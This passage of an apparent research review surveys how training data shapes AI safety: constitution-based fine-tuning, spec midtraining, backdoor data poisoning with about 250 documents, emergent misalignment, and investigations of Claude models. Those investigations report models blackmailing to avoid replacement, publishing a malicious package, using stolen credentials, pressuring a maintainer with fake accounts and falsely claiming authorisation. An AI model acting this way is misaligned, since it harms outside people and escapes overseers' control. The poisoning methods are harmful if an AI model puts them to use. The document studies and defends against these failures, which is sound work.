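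Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these improved responses itself, so it could already produce them when prompted with the right text, and training made them its default. As with the single refusal, little data was needed because of what the model could already do. The token count also excludes the work of writing the constitution and the several rounds of generation used to produce each example.

The model trained on advice also did better than either of the models trained on near-test scenarios on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test can remove the failures it measures while leaving similar ones elsewhere, which also makes the test less useful for detecting them. Their own best scores may be slightly too high, because they compared many versions of their datasets on the same three honeypots. The broader assessment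 is a partial check on this.

In one reinforcement learning experiment, adding more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed made scores on the honeypots improve somewhat faster, even though the users' harmful requests stayed the same. One likely reason is that a model trained on refusals only in plain chats could learn to refuse unless there are tools, just as a model trained on refusals only in English could learn to make an exception for Welsh.

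Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. These included articles about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and few were related to the tests. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. This amount is not directly comparable with the 3 million tokens of advice, because the document experiments began with a pretrained model and added only general chat training, while the advice experiments began with Claude Sonnet 4.

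### Reasons before examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how documents and examples work together. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on documents that discuss its "spec", a written description of the behaviour its developers want and the reasons for it. It is then fine-tuned on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

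In an experiment on cheese preferences, the documents changed how a model generalised from the same conversations. The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and conversations together.

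The cheese examples fit both values equally well, so no number of them could show which one the developer intended. The model generalised from them according to its inductive bias, which the documents had changed. In the bounds that weight each hypothesis separately, this change corresponds to giving the intended rule more weight before training on the examples. The same number of fine-tuning examples led to two different behaviours, so a count of examples is incomplete without a description of the earlier training.

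To study a safety behaviour, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for example, how a fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers. In the test, the model handled email for a company, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The table shows how often two models with 32 billion weights did something harmful.

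| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The researchers ran these experiments with four random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. They also compared specs that shared the same five rules. Adding either reasons for the rules or more detailed rules reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

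Models trained on the documents before fine-tuning did better than the others at every fine-tuning set size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. On Qwen2.5, they matched the others with about 40 times fewer conversations. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These results come from a single seed, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

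The advantage can also disappear. When trained on the largest sets of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 showed almost no harmful behaviour with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues note that midtraining might add little for models that get a lot of reasoning training.

The midtraining documents also count as training data. They came to 41 million tokens in every run, regardless of how many conversations followed. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, that equals 82,000 conversations, more than the largest fine-tuning set. A 40-fold cut, from 80,000 conversations to 2,000, would then remove 39 million tokens of conversations but add 41 million tokens of documents. If conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the same cut would remove 78 million. Midtraining therefore reduces the number of demonstrations much more reliably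 than the total amount of text. It can still be worthwhile, because a developer can generate the documents from a written spec and use them for several behaviours.

Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash with a list of desirable traits. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four of its alignment tests, while midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning. But the team worked on midtraining for weeks before getting a positive result, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Kutasov and colleagues had found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Google's early midtrained models, by contrast, could list the traits more accurately but did not reliably show them in conversation.

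## Experiments on small amounts of harmful data

Researchers also train models on harmful data to study how many examples a behaviour needs. In one set of experiments, about 250 documents taught language models to respond to a trigger phrase, regardless of how much other text the models trained on. In another, about 300 examples of bad advice made a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The results depend heavily on which examples the researchers choose and what other data they mix in.

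### A constant number of documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can install one by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents that teach the behaviour. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same share amounts to more documents.

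Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of a backdoor depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

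The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's training data this was at the usual 20 tokens per weight, and how many documents each model would have needed if the share had to match the smallest model's.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
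| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the attack had required poisoned documents to make up 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 of them. When the number required is constant, a bigger training set doesn't protect the model by diluting the poison, and it gives an attacker more places to insert documents.

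Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

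These behaviours are narrow. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and the models that switched to German or complied with harmful requests could already do so, so the poisoned data only had to connect an existing ability to a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

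### Why clean data do not cancel a trigger

Learning theory gives a reason to expect the number of poisoned examples needed to stay constant as the clean dataset grows. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies classifiers that combine features of their input. The trigger changes a feature that is always zero in clean data, so clean examples contain no information about how the classifier should use it. The learner can therefore use this feature to fit the poisoned examples and the other features to fit the clean ones. Manoj and Blum describe this as "learning two classifiers in one".

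The number of poisoned examples needed provably follows the ordinary PAC formula for the realizable case, applied only to inputs with the trigger. This is because a rule that fits the whole training set also fits every poisoned example, and the poisoned examples are a random sample of inputs with the trigger. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula.

For instance, a learner that chooses from a million rules needs about 170 poisoned examples for a 10% failure rate at 95% confidence, whether it has a thousand clean examples or a trillion. The resemblance to 250 is a coincidence, since the same formula gives trillions of examples for the VC dimension of a small language model, about 2 × 10^11. The theorem explains why the number could be constant but not why it is so low. It also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly, which a language model does not do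 during pretraining.

A class of models can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum measure this capacity by how many separate sets of irrelevant inputs the class can label in every possible way without changing its answers on clean data. The experiments with random labels showed that large neural networks have a great deal of spare capacity.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, based on an exact analysis of a single artificial neuron. Let π be the poisoned share of one class of training examples and α be how far the trigger moves an input. The backdoor's success depends on π × α^2 if the neuron's features are fixed, but on π × α^4 if the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, so a much smaller poisoned share can be enough in the second case.

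This explanation from Seddik and Seddik accounts for only part of the near-constant number. Between the smallest and largest models in the table above, the poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22. By their formulas, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong to compensate if the features are fixed, and 2.2 times as strong if the neuron can learn them. Souly and colleagues needed no such increase. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, and Seddik and Seddik leave finite samples to future work.

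Other results show that 250 documents are not always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex triggered behaviour that had to survive further training on clean data. With 2,500 documents, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even though they counted a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced it. This figure comes from a single training run.

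### When the share matters

The explanation based on separate learning problems applies only if the clean data do not contradict the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the two often conflict. For example, if some training documents state a false fact and others state the true one, their proportions should matter because both bear on the same question.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports an experiment in which models continued pretraining on text containing false facts. The models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned, 27–33% of the time at 50%, and more than 55% of the time at 90% or above. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise models general damage to performance on clean text as a function of the poisoned share.

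*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how far poisoned text shifts a model's preference between two named entities. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Instruction tuning removed much of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the model with 65 million weights and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

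If the training set stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises with their share, so a curve like this can't show which one matters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) compares the two more directly, using fine-tuning sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples passed on an attitude towards a particular entity without showing visible signs of it. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their absolute number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

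### When clean data strengthen the effect

Clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, write lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt mentioned a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

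Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the 5,000 lists, the name and the task of continuing a number sequence always occur together, so either could account for the influence of the German instruction. Training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the German does not appear. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. With n poisoned and N clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger is

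L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qN))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 25% with any amount of clean data. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B also needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones.

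This is the same effect as with refusals, where a model learned from matched harmless requests which feature of a request mattered. It makes a dataset hard to audit in parts, because testing the harmful examples alone can miss most of their effect. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the stated criterion for success instead of doing the task properly. Each example included a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, little more than the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the examples made up only 20% of a training set of the same size and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

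The regression model does not explain every result. For example, 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach another small model the German behaviour without any clean data, which the formula rules out.

### Emergent misalignment

In the next group of experiments, the harmful data have no trigger, and training on them changes the models' behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. Fine-tuning on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which apparently depended on what the examples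 implied about the assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with 6,000 incorrect answers in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training were about equally susceptible.

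Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, even though rewards carry much less information than written answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Other experiments used mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples (1,500) or 75% of the code examples (4,500) were incorrect. One internal feature associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was incorrect, although the model still showed no misalignment in tests.

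Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with far less data. When they fine-tuned the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs on secure ones instead, about 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced them to 0.5% in a similar number of steps, although the original harm came from code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The good examples, like the single example that restored refusals, only had to bring back behaviour the model had learned earlier.

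Comparing 6,000 with 120 overstates the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the smallest number that would have worked. Later experiments produced emergent misalignment with about 300 examples.

### Which examples do the harm

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice from OpenAI's datasets, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, up from less than 5% before.

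For each training example, they estimated how much giving it slightly more weight would increase misaligned answers. The estimate compares the gradient (the direction of change in the model's parameters) that makes the model fit that example better with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they trained new models on different selections of examples, with 12 runs for each selection.

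| Training data | Examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the bad advice | 5,900 | about 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | 4,720 | about 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | 4,720 | almost 55% |
| One selected 5% | 295 | up to 60% |
| Another selected 5% | 295 | 20% |

Training on a random 5% of the data caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset, and randomly removing 20% of the data made almost no difference. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, was not enough to reproduce the misalignment. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% until the model had trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, most of the misalignment returned. The least influential 1% had hardly any effect even when repeated.

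It was hard to tell from reading the examples which would be influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the relationship was moderate. Wang and colleagues had also found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A classifier that detects harmful text explained only part of the difference in influence. The influential examples also varied between models. For career and education advice, the influence scores of some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while repeated runs of the same model agreed closely.

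Part of the difference may reflect how well the models learned the training task. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced how often a model gave bad advice on the original subject, from about 95% of the time to just under 80%.

These results make a count of examples hard to interpret by itself. PAC bounds can use a count because they assume random draws, and random selections of bad advice did give consistent results. But attackers and developers who filter data choose examples deliberately. Depending on the selection, 295 examples can produce a misalignment rate of 20% or 60%, so a curve based on random samples sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the data needed.

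An example's effect also depends on the rest of the dataset. In OpenAI's experiments, 300 examples of bad health advice among 5,700 good ones caused no measurable misalignment, while Paulo and colleagues found that 295 bad examples alone had about as much effect as 5,900. The models and subjects differed, but one would expect this contrast without a trigger, since good advice directly contradicts bad advice. Influence scores do not capture such interactions because they rate each example separately. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the same 5,000 lists of numbers had either no effect or a very large one, depending on the data around them.

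### Persona or distance

There are two main explanations for why so few bad examples have such broad effects. One, proposed by Wang and colleagues, is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening such a persona makes bad advice more likely, which reduces the loss on the training examples. The persona also has other bad habits, so the model misbehaves on other subjects too.

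They support this with an analysis of GPT-4o's internal activations, which they split into about two million features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, fits the training data with a lower loss, and had more influence during pretraining. In that case, a bias towards simple rules would favour "be malicious" over "be malicious only about careers".

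Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance between the model's internal activations on each prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. After training, another model scored how harmful the answers were. Answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the models' answers before harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

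This correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes it stronger than it would be for individual prompts. For three of the four training datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. That could explain part of the correlation, but it does not explain the result for insecure code. Distance also did not predict how harmfulness changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to the end. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted those changes better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

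Three of their other experiments bear on the persona explanation. Training examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in another copy trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. This counts against the idea that all misaligned models share a single direction, but Wang and colleagues had already found several persona features, with a different pattern for code than for advice.

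In the third experiment, Li and colleagues instructed untrained models to act evil. On average, the harmfulness of the models' answers had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08). Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. However, the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69. The comparison also rules out only a persona that is equally active on every prompt. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona more on prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

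Neither paper derives the number of examples needed, but the explanations imply different numbers. If training selects a persona that already exists, the examples only have to supply enough information to pick it out. This is a short description in the sense used by the compression bounds, so a few hundred examples could be enough, and misbehaviour should appear on many subjects at about the same point in training. If the effect depends on a prompt's distance from the training data, close prompts should need few examples, and distant ones should need many more or examples of a different kind.

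The existing results fit both explanations. In OpenAI's experiments, misalignment appeared with a smaller share of bad data for health advice than for code. The distance explanation would predict this, because nearly a quarter of the test questions were about health. But bad health advice may also be better evidence of a malicious persona than insecure code, which a careless programmer could write.

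Learning curves could help separate the persona explanation from the distance explanation. Researchers could train copies of a model on 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 bad examples and plot misbehaviour separately for prompts near to and distant from the training data. Under the persona explanation, both curves should rise at about the same number of examples, while under the distance explanation, the curve for distant prompts should rise later or stay low. Researchers could also check whether the activity of persona features predicts misbehaviour among prompts at the same distance from the training data.

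Training on correct health advice repaired a model that had been trained on insecure code, as one would expect if the advice weakened a general persona. But many of the test questions asked for advice, often about health, so the closeness of the good examples to the test questions could also explain the repair. A clearer experiment would use good examples that are far from both the harmful data and the test questions. If a few hundred of these restored normal behaviour everywhere, that would favour the persona explanation, whereas a repair limited to prompts close to the good examples would favour the distance explanation.

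## What deployed models show

Evidence from commercial models is much less controlled than the experiments described so far. Developers keep most of their training data secret, and between releases they change the data, the training methods and often the size of the model together. Developers' reports and investigations of incidents therefore can't show how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour, but they can be used to test the assumptions behind any such number, for example that the situations in training resemble those in use.

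As with human comparisons, a failure may come from too little data or from data that leave out the relevant situations. It may also come from another part of training, such as rewards for finishing a task by any means, which work against even well-chosen examples.

### Claude 4 and the missing tools

The most detailed diagnosis concerns Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in May 2025. In the honeypot tests described earlier, these models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage when they worked as agents. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

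- The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behaviour.
- The models had generalised badly from other training, such as training in practical skills.
- The safety training had a gap, and there the models fell back on patterns from pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting. By their account, an agent facing a honeypot treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in fiction.

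One test of this idea changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt used a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", so some of the safety training had evidently become tied to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so detachment from that character can't explain the whole failure.

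Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing how a model predicts AI characters will behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, then gave it general chat training. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet the model misbehaved less than a copy trained without the stories. This is what one would expect if the bad behaviour came from pretraining.

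To check the other two explanations, they tracked several versions of a small model during reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Misaligned behaviour became less common during this training, even in the version with no special preparation. If harmlessness training had been rewarding blackmail, blackmail should have become more common. The result is weaker evidence against bad generalisation from training in other skills, because these runs did not include that training.

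The lack of tools in Claude 4's data cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because the best remedy, 3 million tokens of ethical advice that reduced it to about 1%, also consisted of chats without tools. The data may have lacked cases in which someone could reach a reasonable goal by unethical means, along with the reasons for not doing so. The format mattered too, since adding descriptions of unused tools helped a little.

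Claude 4's failure therefore seems to have come more from the wrong kind of data than from too little data. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not published the size of the chat dataset or trained a version of Claude 4 with more of the same chats.

### Passing the test and behaving well elsewhere

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the honeypots, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic instead used the broader methods that Kutasov and colleagues had developed, such as documents about the constitution and more varied safety training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypot tests.

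The two models look almost equally safe on these tests, but in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This is consistent with the theory of distribution shift.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because Opus models belong to a different product line from Sonnet models and Anthropic also changed its training tasks and rewards in other ways. The experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence that the choice of data mattered. In those experiments, ethical advice worked better than near-test scenarios on a broader assessment.

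In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) tested its models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Opus 4.5 was among the worst, along with Sonnet 4.5 and the Claude 4 models. Broader training had improved Opus 4.5's behaviour in some unfamiliar situations, but not in these.

### Attacks on real systems

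Anthropic ran that test after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret data in a fictional scenario. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those machines to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

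Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because the explanation relied on the models' own accounts of their beliefs. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs after only 1% of its actions. The model could usually recognise a real system, so a lack of examples of real systems does not explain the failure.

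The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, about the same share as before. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

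Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, by attacking a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When the researchers interrupted replays to question it, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

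Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, with internet access deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

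*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared how the model judged this attack with how it acted. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces a model's history to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

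With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued attacking in all 25 runs, counting preparations for an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

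### What the training may have lacked

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would resemble the Claude 4 problem, in which the data covered conversation much better than action. They could not test the idea because they lacked details of the training process.

Another possibility is that the model tends to continue whatever it has started. The replays began with an attack already planned or under way, whereas a direct question interrupts the task. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. If this is the cause, examples of refusing at the start of a task may not help much, and the training data would need examples of a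 model changing course partway through.

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. However, it now considers it a mistake to have left out a few training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned reward only by accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, and it released the version without them, which employees found much more usable.

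A follow-up experiment compared the released model with a version trained on more alignment tasks, starting from the same intermediate checkpoint. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) in 12 simulated scenarios.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning | about 5.2 |
| Released model | about 4.1 |
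| Version with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 |

This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the investigations, and it suggests that missing data contributed to the failure. It can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more varied tasks. Anthropic also does not give the number of tasks, so nobody can use the result to estimate how many would be enough.

The model may also have learned from its training that unfamiliar surroundings are usually simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, it justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It was correct, and Anthropic suggests that such training could bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. More simulated tasks of the same kind would not correct this, because that assumption would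 be true in all of them. A developer could instead reward careful behaviour in simulations, so that the right action doesn't depend on whether the model thinks its surroundings are real.

Extra safety examples might not be enough if the rest of training rewards the opposite behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, but they describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic's figures are some evidence against this, because a behaviour that training rewarded should have become more common, but the share of Mythos 5's training episodes with biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late. However, these were mild cases, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the severe form in the incident. The published evidence therefore does not show whether more safety data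 alone would have prevented the attacks.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

Later Claude models behaved better in simulations of these incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

Better training is one explanation for the improvement, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

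A model that suspects a simulation may instead attack more readily than it would in real use, because it thinks its targets are fake, so a simulated test could overstate the danger. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model appeared to treat at least part of the situation as fake. Opus 5's rate was much higher than in the institute's scenarios, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack anyone in ordinary use.

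Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem in Mythos 5 because they never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The failure appeared only under those conditions, so running more of the existing exercises would not have exposed it.

### What an outside review could conclude

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarised METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

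In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis could improve it in places.

METR later agreed that the risk was low, but this does not show that Anthropic had used enough safety data, or the right kind. A model could have learned none of the intended behaviour and still pose little risk of catastrophe if it lacked the ability to cause one.
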